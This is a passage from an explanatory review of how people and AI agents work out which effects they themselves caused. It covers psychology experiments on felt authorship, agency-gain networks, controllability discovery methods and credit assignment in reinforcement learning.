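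A comparator can wrongly attribute an agent's own mistakes to something else. Suppose the clean-up agent predicts the shared folder's listing before it runs its script, and expects the budget spreadsheet to survive. If the spreadsheet disappears, the listing no longer matches the prediction, so a comparator would attribute the loss to something other than the agent. That is correct if the sync program deleted the file, but wrong if the script had a bug. The coding agent that deleted 48,000 files would have misattributed the damage for the same reason. A comparator makes this error whenever an agent fails to foresee an effect of its own actions, as happens in most accidents.

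Suppose the agent tries to delete an old draft just after the sync program has removed it. The listing matches the agent's prediction, so a comparator would attribute the deletion to the agent. But a match shows only that the prediction was right, and it might have been right without the action.

### Inferring authorship afterwards

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, proposed that people infer that they caused an action in much the same way they infer any other cause. In their example, a person looking at a tree on a windless day thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, the person would probably start to feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argued that people feel they willed an action when they think of it just before it happens, the thought matches the action, and nothing else seems to have caused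 it.

- **Priority.** The thought comes before the action, at a suitable interval.
- **Consistency.** The thought fits the action. Thinking of the branch and seeing a nearby chicken drop to its knees would not do.
- **Exclusivity.** There is no other apparent cause, such as a lumberjack pulling on the branch.

The inference can fail because the thought and the action might share an unconscious cause, a confounder like the alert in the server example. Wegner and Wheatley conclude that a feeling of will is some evidence that the mind caused an action, but never proof.

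Their experiment tested priority. Each of 51 students sat opposite a confederate, an assistant posing as another student, and the two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. They stopped roughly every 30 seconds, and each rated the stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0%) to "I intended to make the stop" (100%). The student wore headphones and occasionally heard a word, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the confederate followed secret instructions and forced the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

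The students rated these forced stops as 52% intended on average, only slightly below the 56% they gave the stops that the confederate had left to them. They rated forced stops higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after, as the priority condition predicts. The words did not seem to guide the students' movements. When students stopped freely, they ended up an average of 7.60 centimetres from a toy they had just heard named, compared with 7.83 centimetres when the word named something not in the picture.

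The experiment's evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The confederate could not always force the stop, so each timing has only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and just eight students gave ratings for all four timings. The students also had their hands on the board, were moving it, and knew that a stop was due. They may have correctly felt that they were acting jointly and misjudged only their share, which is a smaller mistake than believing that a thought had moved the board.

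Helpers make the opposite mistake in facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which they support a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. Controlled tests showed that the messages came from the helpers, most of whom sincerely believed they came from the disabled person. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, reproduced the effect with 19 students. Each student put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a confederate rested two fingers on top. The student had to sense which key the confederate wanted to press, and press it. The confederate wore headphones but heard no questions, and so had no answers to convey.

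The students nevertheless answered 87% of the easy questions correctly, such as whether a year has 15 months. They had to be using their own knowledge, yet on average they credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers. Every student gave the partner some credit, and six of the 19 gave more than half. The credit they gave was unrelated to how many easy questions they got right, but it correlated strongly (0.80) with their belief that the technique works. The researchers measured that belief after the session, so the experience may have partly shaped it.

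These students had commanded every key press and felt every key go down. On the comparator account, the match between command and sensation should have let them recognize the presses as their own. A defender could reply that they did recognize them, and were wrong only about where the answers came from, which comparing finger movements could not reveal. That reply is fair, but it limits the comparator to body movements. Some other process would then have to identify who chose an answer or whose script led to a deletion.

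Wegner's account explains both experiments, since hearing the word gives people a prior thought and the partner's fingers are a rival cause. It is less suited to effects that arise before any interpretation, such as people's tendency to feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, notes that inference after the fact has trouble explaining this weakening, whereas a prediction that cancels part of the sensation explains it easily. The two accounts are compatible if we treat the motor prediction as a fast, detailed test of consistency, and inference as what people fall back on when several causes would fit.

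### A button that may do nothing

Other people's hands complicate both of those experiments. In a task that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson made famous in 1979, there is only a button and a green light. On each round the participant presses the button or doesn't, and the light comes on or doesn't. At the end, the participant says how much control they had. The standard measure of actual control is

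ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press).

Unlike the restarts in the server example, the participants' presses have no common cause with the outcome, because participants choose freely when to press. The observed difference therefore equals the effect of an intervention, apart from chance variation, and the participants have seen all the data they need.

People misjudge how much control they have over events. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reviews experiments in which pressing a button had no effect on whether a light came on. When the light came on in 75% of rounds, whether or not people pressed the button, they felt they had a moderate degree of control. When it came on rarely, they judged their control to be close to zero. Psychologists call this the outcome density effect.

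A likely reason is that people give too much weight to the rounds in which they pressed and the light came on. Suppose there are 40 rounds, and the light comes on in three quarters of them whatever the participant does. Someone who presses 32 times sees 24 presses followed by the light, and 6 lights without a press. Someone who presses 8 times sees 6 presses followed by the light, and 24 lights without a press. ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 for both, but the participant who pressed more saw four times as many coincidences of press and light. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes response frequency as a robust influence on the illusion. The same bias would be a problem in a software agent, because an agent that acts at every step sees many such coincidences and never observes what happens when it waits.

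Alloy and Abramson's best-known conclusion, that depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately than other students, has not held up. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* reports an attempt by Dev and colleagues to replicate it with 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. Participants played 40 rounds in which they had either some control over a light or none, in which case it came on a quarter or three quarters of the time. The researchers found no evidence linking depressive symptoms to illusory control, and in the online group the more depressed participants overestimated their control. *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010) found that patients with major depression underestimated the control they did have, which looks more like pessimism than accuracy.

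Both accounts of authorship predict the illusion itself. A participant who presses and expects the light will be right three times in four. Each success counts as a match between prediction and outcome in the comparator account, and as consistency with prior thought in Wegner's. Wegner and Wheatley add that people usually imagine success beforehand, so success tends to fit their thoughts.

The accounts explain people's correct judgments less well. People are sensitive to quite small changes in ΔP. For example, one button's light might come on 75% of the time after a press and never otherwise, while another's comes on 75% of the time whether or not the button is pressed. Pressing leads to the same number of matches in both cases, so only the rounds without a press can distinguish the buttons. Exclusivity comes closest to covering these rounds, because a light that often comes on by itself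 must have some other cause, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them. The accounts lack a second prediction, of what would happen without the action, to compare with the first.

### A network that alters one of its own inputs

Ye built both predictions into an artificial system. The system is a gated recurrent unit, a small network that carries a state of 192 numbers from one step to the next and never resets it. The network receives four input channels, each a mixture of two waves plus noise, and must predict their next values. In the experiments with actions, the action is a single number, which the environment doubles and adds to the first channel. The other three channels are exogenous, meaning that the action does not affect them.

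To measure how much difference knowing the action makes, Ye trains two predictors on the same state. One also receives the action and the other does not. Agency gain is the difference between their errors:

A = Err_world − Err_self = ‖o − ô_world‖² − ‖o − ô_self‖²

Here o is the next observation, ô_world is the prediction made without the action, and ô_self is the prediction made with it. If the error is 0.50 without the action and 0.10 with it, the agency gain is 0.40, or 80% of the original error. Ye measured a similar reduction, averaging 84% over five runs with different random starting points.

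Agency gain differs from causation because it rewards only actions that can't be predicted from the state. An agent that always does the same thing may change the world a great deal and still score zero, since the predictor without the action learns the usual result. When Ye trained the network directly to increase its agency gain, it converged on an almost constant action and the gain vanished. Ye succeeded by generating four candidate actions at each step and executing the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. The agent that restarts a server exactly when there is an alert would also have zero agency gain, even on the server where restarts fix the problem, because the restart can be predicted from the alert.

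Ye also replaced the action input to the predictor that receives it with zero, while the real action continued to affect the first channel. The predictor's error rose about 17-fold, so it was relying on the action. This test has its own flaw, though, because networks that had settled on a constant action also showed rises, of up to about 140-fold, merely because their predictors had learned to assume that constant.

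In earlier experiments, Ye compared two versions of the network. In one, a fixed calculation on the network's state produced the actions. In the control version, a random process produced actions with the same mean, variance and persistence from step to step. The control actions still have effects, since Ye describes them as mimicking the disturbance to the signal. But the network's state doesn't influence them, so there is no loop from the network to the world and back.

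| | Network's state produces the actions | Matched random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal prediction accuracy regained after the actions stop | 74.8% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy of reading "I am acting" from the state, during training for it | 95.3% | 91.9% |
| The same accuracy, after removal of the training signal | 94.9% | 53.9% |

For the first row, Ye cut off the actions for 2,000 steps and watched the predictions recover. The network in the loop did better, which fits the idea that it had separated its own contribution from the underlying waves. Ye treats this result as suggestive and puts more weight on the other test. In that test, bursts of action alternated with quiet periods, and both networks learned to represent whether they were currently acting, with the help of an extra training signal. After another 5,000 steps without that signal, the network in the loop had kept the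 information almost intact, while the control had fallen nearly to chance (50%).

Ye interprets the result to mean that a network keeps a representation of itself only while it is useful for prediction, and that such representations are under a kind of selection pressure. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because Ye held all the network's weights fixed during the final 5,000 steps, so no learning could preserve a useful signal or discard a useless one. It shows that what the first network had learned carried over to new input, while what the control network had learned did not. Usefulness may explain this difference, but only through its effect earlier, during training. And if the random bursts still disturbed the first channel, as the description of the control implies, tracking them should have helped the control network's predictions too.

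### Using an action without recording it

The current input partly reveals whether the network is acting now, so a harder test is whether its state records that it was acting a moment ago. Ye labelled the 50 steps after each burst as a separate category and trained the network to distinguish them from bursts and from long quiet periods. A linear probe applied to the state afterwards correctly identified only 12.3% of those steps, even though the network could compensate for its own actions when predicting.

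Ye calls this the encoding gap, and five further experiments failed to close it. Making the actions 50% stronger added 1.9 percentage points. A slowly fading average of the network's state reached at most 34%. A more powerful, nonlinear probe did worse than the simple one, at 1.4%, which suggests that the probe was not the limiting factor.

Ye tested whether the network used its actions while it was acting, but tested whether it encoded them after it had stopped, which helps explain the gap. The network needs an action for prediction only when that action affects the channel, which in this experiment happened immediately. Once the burst ends, there is nothing left to correct for, so the prediction task gives the network no reason to remember it.

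What closed much of the gap was a fifth input, a fading trace of the network's own recent activity:

τ(t) = 0.95 τ(t − 1) + 0.05 |a(t)|

When the actions stop, the trace loses 5% of its value at each step, so it halves in about 14 steps and is down to roughly 8% after 50. With the trace added and the training unchanged, the probe recognised 56.5% of the steps after a burst. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. Ye's point is that training pressure alone did not produce the record and a dedicated input did, which is close to the possible objection that the trace almost gives the network the answer. The network didn't need the trace to make use of its actions, since knowing the action removed 80.7% of the error with the trace and 81.1% without it.

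The order of training also mattered. When the network learned to perceive and to choose its actions at the same time, the results varied widely with the learning rate, because each change in its behaviour changed the input it was learning to predict. Ye got the best result, 66.3%, by training perception with random actions until it settled, then training the choice of actions.

For a language-model agent, the text of its trajectory serves as this trace. If the software around the agent shortens a long trajectory and drops the command that ran the script, Ye's result gives some reason to doubt that another record remains inside the model. Whether language models can recognise their own text without being told is a separate question.

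An agent can keep a good record of what it caused without changing what it does next. In *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, Han (2026) rebuilt Ye's pair of predictors in two versions of a simple agent that could choose a tempting but harmful action. Only one version used its self-caused experiences to adjust its long-term preferences. Their agency gains were nearly equal, at 0.828 and 0.825, and both avoided the harmful action while they could consult their memories of past episodes. After Han erased those memories, the first version still avoided it in all 40 runs and the second in none. The contrast is partly built in, because Han had prevented experience from shaping the second version's lasting preferences, but it shows that a high agency gain guarantees very little about later behaviour.

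It is unclear how far any of this applies to larger systems. Ye's figures come from single runs, except in the comparison of ways to choose actions, so we can't tell how much of the difference between 74.8% and 57.2% is due to chance. The percentages also depend on how strong the actions are relative to the signal. On a second, chaotic signal, knowing the action removed 99.5% of the error, which Ye attributes to the signal's smaller range and not to any greater influence. Attempts to extend the method to movement on a two-dimensional grid mostly failed. An attempt to have the network recognise when another agent had acted had a success rate below 3%. In the shared folder, such a system might learn that it hadn't deleted the spreadsheet, but not whether the sync program or a colleague had.

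Ye's network also had an easy task, because it received only four clean numbers and its action always affected the same one. A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixels at each step and has to find out which of them its actions affect.

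## Learning which parts of the world one controls

Something in an agent's observations is controllable if the agent's choice of action can change it. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, define this in terms of interventions. Take one dimension of the observation, meaning one of the numbers that the agent receives at each step, and call it o. It is controllable if, for some action value u and some delay of h steps,

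P(o at t + h | do(action at t = u)) ≠ P(o at t + h).

The pixels that show a robot's own arm meet this condition, but those that show a tree outside the window do not. The condition includes a delay because some effects take time, as when the arm knocks over the first domino in a row.

This definition covers what an agent can affect at some time, but not necessarily now. A robot can move cups, but not while its gripper is at the other end of the table. If the gripper is beside the cup and moves away, the robot could have pushed the cup but didn't. Likewise, an agent with write access to the shared folder could have deleted the budget spreadsheet at any time, but that doesn't show that it did.

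### Guessing the action from its effects

An inverse dynamics model takes two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. In the video game Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a road full of cars. If the chicken is higher in the second frame, the action was probably "up". The cars have moved too, but they would have moved whatever the player did, so their movement doesn't help identify the action. To predict well, a network has to rely on the part of the picture that the action changed, and nobody needs to label that part in advance.

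Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, built a model of this kind that also shows where it is looking. It divides the picture into a 9 × 9 grid. For each cell, one small network computes a set of scores e, one score per possible action, from the cell's content and how it has changed since the last frame. Another network gives each cell an attention weight α, and the weights add up to 1. The prediction is

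P(action) = softmax(Σ α · e),

where the sum runs over all 81 cells and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The cell with the largest weight serves as an estimate of where the player's character is.

The training loss has three terms:

L = L_action + Σ L_cell − λH(α).

The first term penalises the model for giving the true action a low probability. The second applies the same penalty to each cell's prediction, so that the predictions keep improving even when the attention is on the wrong cells. H(α) is the entropy of the weights, which is high when they are spread evenly. Subtracting it discourages the model from concentrating the weights on one cell when nothing in the picture reveals the action.

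Choi and colleagues added the last two terms because the basic method works poorly in several situations. Some actions have no effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, pressing a button in the middle of a jump does nothing, so the two frames contain no information about which button was pressed. If the policy nearly always chooses the same action, the model can guess the action correctly without using the frames, much as a constant action reduced the agency gain in Ye's network to zero. Finally, the data change as the policy learns. When the agent first reached the second room of Montezuma's Revenge, the model's estimates of the agent's position got worse until the model had learned the new room. The extra terms make training more robust, but they can't supply information that the frames lack.

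The researchers checked the estimates of the agent's position against the game's memory in four games, and the estimates were typically one or two cells off. The agent then earned a bonus of 1/√n for being in a situation it had visited n times before, which encouraged it to explore. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the bonus raised the score of a standard learning algorithm from 13 to 6,635, close to the 6,600 it scored when given the agent's true position. On Venture, however, it scored 204 with the estimated position and 1,100 with the true one. The scores don't measure self-location alone, because the bonus also depended on which room the agent was in and how much reward it had collected.

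### Looking several steps ahead

An inverse model that is given only one step at a time can predict every action correctly and still confuse different places. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a row of six rooms, staying put if it walks into an end wall, and the model labels the rooms A, B, C, A, B, C. A move to the right leads from A to B, B to C or C to A, and a move to the left does the reverse. Walking into the left wall gives A to A, and walking into the right wall gives C to C. The three labels are enough to identify every action, so training doesn't force the model to distinguish room 2 from room 5.

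Suppose the model now receives the agent's location after three steps and predicts the first of the three actions. Starting from room 5, the only way to end in room 2 is left, left, left, and the only way to end in room 5 is right, right, left. If both rooms have the label B, the model receives the same input in both cases, B to B, and can only pick left or right at random. It can do better only by giving the two rooms different labels.

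Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, turned this idea into a method called AC-State. An encoder f compresses each observation x into one of a limited number of states, and training minimises

−log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k),

with the number of steps k drawn at random up to some maximum. Among the encoders that do this equally well, the method prefers the one with the fewest distinct states. Without that preference, f could simply copy the whole image, tree and all. Lamb and colleagues tried the method on a real robot arm with nine positions. A one-step inverse model merged three positions that were far apart, while AC-State recovered all nine.

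They also proved, under several assumptions, that with unlimited data AC-State finds exactly the controllable part of the state and discards everything else.

- The controllable part has a finite number of states and changes deterministically.
- The agent can get from any of these states to any other in at most D steps.
- The exogenous part never interacts with the controllable part. Dietterich and colleagues' definition is looser, since it lets the exogenous part influence the rest.
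- The policy that collects the data ignores the exogenous part and tries every action in every controllable state.

These conditions are demanding. Lamb and colleagues point out that the second excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot damaging itself. It would also exclude deleting the only copy of a file.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that the method can fail even when all the conditions hold. The original proof assumed that looking D steps ahead was always enough, but telling two states apart may require a longer path. Levine and colleagues give an example with four states in which D is 3 and the model has to look 4 steps ahead. They prove that if any number of steps is enough, 2D² + D steps are. For the six rooms, where D is 5, this is 55 steps.

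Sometimes no number of steps is enough to separate two states. A knight on a chessboard moves to a square of the opposite colour every time, so from a given start it can't reach both a light and a dark square in the same number of moves. Since the model receives k, the number of moves, it may never need to distinguish the two squares as destinations, and may merge them. Levine and colleagues propose adding a forward model, which predicts the next encoded state from the current one and the action. This prediction fails if the encoder merges two squares that lead to different places, so the encoder has to keep them apart.

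### Distractors that move with the agent

Agents doing useful work are especially likely to violate the condition on the policy, because they react to things they don't control. Imagine an agent that lowers the blinds in an office as the sunlight gets stronger. It receives a noisy reading of the blinds' position and a picture of the car park outside. The agent lowers the blinds exactly when the car park gets brighter, so the car park's brightness helps predict the action, and an inverse model will use it.

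Liu and colleagues give a set of equations that fits this case. Let C be the sunlight, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each other Greek letter except β be independent noise:

action a = C + ξ; blinds s = βa + η; car park d = C + ε.

Suppose that β = 1 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both the action and the car park, and 1 in the reading of the blinds. The action then has a correlation of 0.99 with the car park but only 0.71 with the blinds. A method that ranks signals by their correlation with the action would conclude that the agent controls the car park. If the agent instead sets the blinds at random, with the same overall variation, the correlation with the car park drops to zero and the correlation with the blinds remains 0.71.

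The sunlight is a confounder, like the alert in the server example. The remedy is again to randomise. Liu and colleagues' method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, works as follows.

1. Run 80 trajectories of 200 steps with an ordinary policy, by default one that combines regular oscillations with a weak response to the state.
2. Run another 80 trajectories in which every action is random.
3. For each dimension of the observation, compute its average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps in each trajectory.
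4. Compare the two sets of trajectories with a t-test, and correct for the number of tests so that only about 5% of the dimensions selected are expected to be false discoveries.
5. Keep the dimensions that differ between the sets, and hide the others from the agent when it learns its task.

The car park would behave the same way in both sets of trajectories, even if the agent's usual actions closely follow the sun. The whole procedure takes 32,000 steps of interaction and two to three minutes on one processor core.

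For the benchmark, Liu and colleagues took six simulated control tasks and added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the observations. Some were plain noise, some had the same statistics as the real signals, and some drifted during an episode, as rewards tend to. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, with 50 distractors. The mutual-information method was given the number of dimensions to keep, and it kept those most strongly associated with the actions.

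| Task | All dimensions | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by randomised test | True dimensions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 12 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Running (cheetah) | 113 | 38 | 479 | 472 |
| Spinning a finger | 365 | 1 | 587 | 775 |
| Walking | 902 | 129 | 792 | 785 |
| Hopping | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the randomised test did as well as knowing the true dimensions in 11 of 12 settings. That count includes hopping, where no agent learned much. In the walking task, agents did well even with 50 distractors left in, and the test helped only when there were 100. A small error in choosing dimensions can greatly reduce the return. In the reaching task, multi-step inverse dynamics chose six dimensions, two of which were distractors, and the return was 28.

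These distractors did not share a hidden cause with the actions, so a further experiment added a hidden process that disturbed the ordinary policy's actions and also drove 12 extra distractors. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of chosen dimensions that are controllable with the share of controllable dimensions that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | No hidden cause | Hidden cause of actions and distractors |
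|---|---|---|
| Randomised test | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| Multi-step inverse dynamics | 0.870 | 0.733 |
| Mutual information | 0.919 | 0.403 |

In the walking task, mutual information accepted 11.8 of the 12 confounded distractors on average, inverse dynamics 8.4 and the randomised test 0.2. This is strong evidence that randomising matters, but weaker evidence against inverse dynamics itself, because Liu and colleagues trained the inverse model only on the ordinary policy's trajectories, whereas their own method also used the random ones. The experiment doesn't include an inverse model trained on random actions, which would meet Lamb and colleagues' condition on the policy.

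The test measures how much a dimension changes from step to step, so it misses actions that shift a dimension's average level without altering those changes. When Liu and colleagues added six such dimensions to each of three tasks, the test detected between 0% and 7% of them. Adding a second test that compares average levels raised this to 100%.

A more serious limitation is that the agent must be allowed to act at random. That is easy in a simulator, but Liu and colleagues say that physical machines would need a protocol for exploring safely. In the shared folder, an agent running a few thousand random commands would learn which files it can delete by deleting them.

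### Could it, and did it?

A list of controllable dimensions doesn't change from moment to moment, whereas the robot's control over a cup comes and goes. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the control that an agent has in a particular state s. They use the mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′, which is the amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about what happens to the object:

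C(s) = I(S′; A | S = s) = average over actions a of D( P(S′ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ | s) ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P log₂(P/Q) over all outcomes, in bits.

Suppose a gripper is just to the left of a cup and chooses among four directions with equal probability. Moving right pushes the cup 80% of the time, and the other three moves leave it where it is. Overall, the cup moves with probability ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2. The divergences are

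moving right: 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 bits;

each other move: 1 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits.

The average is ¼ × 1.2 + ¾ × 0.32 = 0.54 bits.

In another case, the gripper is at the far end of the table, and passers-by bump the table often enough that the cup still moves 20% of the time. The probability that it moves is 0.2 whichever way the gripper goes, so every divergence is log₂ 1 = 0 and the gripper's influence is 0 bits.

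To estimate the measure, Seitzer and colleagues train a network to predict the object's next position from the state and action, then compare its predictions for 64 random actions. The network predicts only one step ahead, so errors don't build up over a long forecast. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), which adopts the same measure, notes this advantage. In a simulated task where an arm picks up an object, a moment with influence scored higher than a moment without it 97% of the time. With physical contact as the criterion, the figure was only 79%. Contact misses moments when the arm is about to touch the object and can already affect it in the next step.

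An agent rewarded only for influencing an object learned to grasp it, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When the reward for influence was added to the task's own reward, an agent reached a 60% success rate four times faster. These results require the agent to observe the full state, which rules out hidden confounders, and someone to divide the state into objects beforehand.

Seitzer and colleagues conclude that their measure can identify when an agent is in control, but not which of its actions are causes. In the example, moving away from the cup contributes 0.32 bits, because knowing that the gripper moved away is enough to know that the cup stayed still. They accept this as a consequence of the but-for test. If the gripper had moved right instead, the cup would probably have moved, so by that test moving away is a cause of the cup staying still.

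Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) try to answer the narrower question of what caused a particular event in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*. In their example, a pusher at position 49 moves two units to the right and pushes a block from 50 to 52, while an obstacle sits behind both of them at 20. Under existing definitions of actual cause, the obstacle's position is a cause of the block's reaching 52, because the obstacle could have been directly in front of the block and stopped it. By the same reasoning, every other object in the room is also a cause, however far away it is.

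To fix this, they divide all possible states into regions. As long as the state stays within a region, the outcome depends only on certain variables. Only the variables that matter in the actual state's region can be causes. Many divisions are possible, so the definition uses the one with the smallest total, found by multiplying the number of states in each region by the number of variables that matter there and adding up the results.

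A smaller version of the example has 12 states. A mover advances by one unless an obstacle occupies the next position, which happens in two states. If the obstacle matters only in those two, the number of relevant variables, summed over all states, is 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14. Treating both variables as relevant everywhere gives 24. The division with the lower total counts the obstacle as a cause only when it is in the way.

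The definition can separate what the agent did from what it could have done because the chosen action can be one of the variables that determine the region, whereas Seitzer and colleagues' measure depends only on the state before the action. If a gripper beside the cup moves away, that case falls into the region where the cup stays put regardless, along with every case where the gripper is across the room. The drawback is that deliberately leaving something alone no longer counts as a cause of its survival.

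Checking every possible division is feasible only in tiny examples. For larger problems, Chuck and colleagues train two networks together. One selects which variables to keep in each state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. The training penalises the number of variables kept and the prediction error. In a simulated pushing task, the method misidentified causes 13% of the time, compared with 22% for the best of three alternatives. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, the figures were 3.6% and 10%. Without careful tuning, the method can identify nothing as a cause, or everything. It also learns from observation alone, so a hidden common cause could mislead it, as can happen with an inverse model.

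### Splitting a world model in two

Many agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. If everything that moves in the training images moves because of the agent, the model can safely attribute every change to the agent's action. *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that models trained this way also attribute background movement to the action when the background is moving by itself. One solution is to build the model so that it separates changes the agent causes from changes it doesn't.

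Iso-Dream (2022) separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't by using two branches. One predicts the controllable part of the scene from its current state and the action, and the other predicts the rest without receiving the action. An inverse dynamics loss on the first branch encourages it to represent whatever the action changes. But that branch could also represent everything else, and sometimes it did, leaving the second branch with almost nothing to learn. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* by feeding the model a batch of hypothetical actions from the same state. The training rewards the first branch for predicting different results for different actions, and penalises the second for doing so.

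Pan and colleagues treat the uncontrollable part as useful information rather than noise. A self-driving car doesn't steer the other cars, but it needs to predict where they will be, so their agent uses the second branch's forecasts before it acts. They also allow the controllable part to affect the uncontrollable part occasionally, since other drivers brake when the agent's car moves into their lane.

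Iso-Dream reconstructs images, which uses capacity on irrelevant detail. More recent models predict only a compressed description of the next image, called a latent. But a model that gives every image the same latent will predict perfectly and be useless. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) prevents this collapse only by training the model to infer each action from the latents before and after it (inverse dynamics), which is impossible if the latents are identical. In one test, the images showed a dot that the agent moved and another that moved at random. Nearly all the variation in the 64-dimensional latent lay in two dimensions, matching the two directions in which the agent could move its dot.

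*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, October 2026) combines this loss with an explicit split of the latent, which has 192 numbers. The model uses the action to predict the next value of the controllable part, which has 128 numbers, but not to predict the uncontrollable part, which has the other 64. Two networks are trained to recover the action, one from each part, and the encoder is trained to make the first succeed and the second fail. A fourth loss term keeps the latent spread out to prevent collapse. The agent plans using only the controllable part.

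The researchers compared CF-JEPA with Ivashkov and colleagues' model and with LeWM, an earlier model that has neither the split nor inverse dynamics. The table shows success rates when two coloured rectangles slide along the edge of the image, with the rates for clean images in brackets.

| Task | LeWM | Ivashkov and colleagues | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a thin arm | 0.07 (0.86) | 0.10 (0.66) | 0.48 (0.61) |
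| Pushing a block | 0.01 (0.96) | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.87 (0.78) |
| Moving a cube | 0.42 (0.74) | 0.84 (0.84) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Crossing two rooms | 0.33 (0.87) | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.95) |

Most of the protection against distractors comes from inverse dynamics, which both newer models use. With two rectangles, the split makes a large difference only for the thin arm, which takes up little of the image. The split matters more with more distractors. In the block-pushing task with 64 rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and the unsplit model 27%. The cube task is weak evidence about the split, because its controller doesn't need the current image. Success there stayed the same even when the researchers turned the camera away from the robot.

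The split also hurts performance on clean images, where CF-JEPA did worse than LeWM at reaching and at pushing a block. Oddly, CF-JEPA pushed blocks better with distractors than without. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the term that spreads out the latent forces the model to put something in the uncontrollable part. Since the clean block-pushing images contain nothing uncontrollable, the model would put information the agent needs in that part, where the planner can't use it. In support of this, they found that the controllable part encoded the block's position and angle more accurately after training with distractors.

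The rectangles were easy distractors in one respect, because they moved at random speeds unrelated to the agent's actions. The experiments therefore don't show how CF-JEPA would handle the car park that brightens whenever the agent lowers the blinds. The model also assumes that the two parts of the world never affect each other, and Byrd and colleagues note that a person working next to the robot would break this assumption.

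## Credit assignment: which of my actions produced this reward

Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. An agent can know what it controls and still not know which of its actions produced a particular reward, because the reward may come long after the action and much of it may be luck.

The usual way to learn from rewards avoids the question. Policy-gradient methods run the policy, look at the result and adjust the probabilities of the actions taken. The basic version, REINFORCE, changes the policy in the direction

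Σ ∇ log π(a | x) · (G − V(x)),

where the sum runs over the steps of the run. π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state x, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction of change that makes a more likely. G is the return from that step onwards, and V(x) is the average return from that state, known as the baseline. If a run goes better than average, every action in it tends to become more likely, whether or not it helped. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first.

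Suppose the clean-up agent makes two choices at random. It either backs up the shared folder, which earns 1 point at once, or skips the backup. Then it sorts the files by name or by date, which doesn't affect the reward. Finally, a colleague gives the job 10 points on a good day and 0 on a bad day. Good and bad days are equally likely, and the agent doesn't influence them. The average return is 5.5.

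| First action | Colleague's day | Return | Credit for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | good | 11 | +5.5 |
| Backup | bad | 1 | −4.5 |
| No backup | good | 10 | +4.5 |
| No backup | bad | 0 | −5.5 |

On a good day, the agent becomes more likely to skip the backup, although skipping it lowered the reward by a point. The sorting gets a credit of +5 or −5, although it has no effect. These errors cancel out over many runs. The average credit is +0.5 for the backup and 0 for the sorting, so the method is unbiased. But the credit for a backup has a standard deviation of 5, so even after 100 backups the standard error is 0.5, as large as the average credit.

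A common way to reduce this variation is to give actions less credit for rewards that come later. This treats delay as a sign that the action didn't matter, which is often wrong. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who stays dry in the afternoon because they took an umbrella in the morning.

### Working backwards from the outcome

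Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed comparing how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it is in the light of what followed. Let h(a | x, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state x, given that it was in state y some number of steps later. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | x, y) / π(a | x) = P(y | x, a) / P(y | x).

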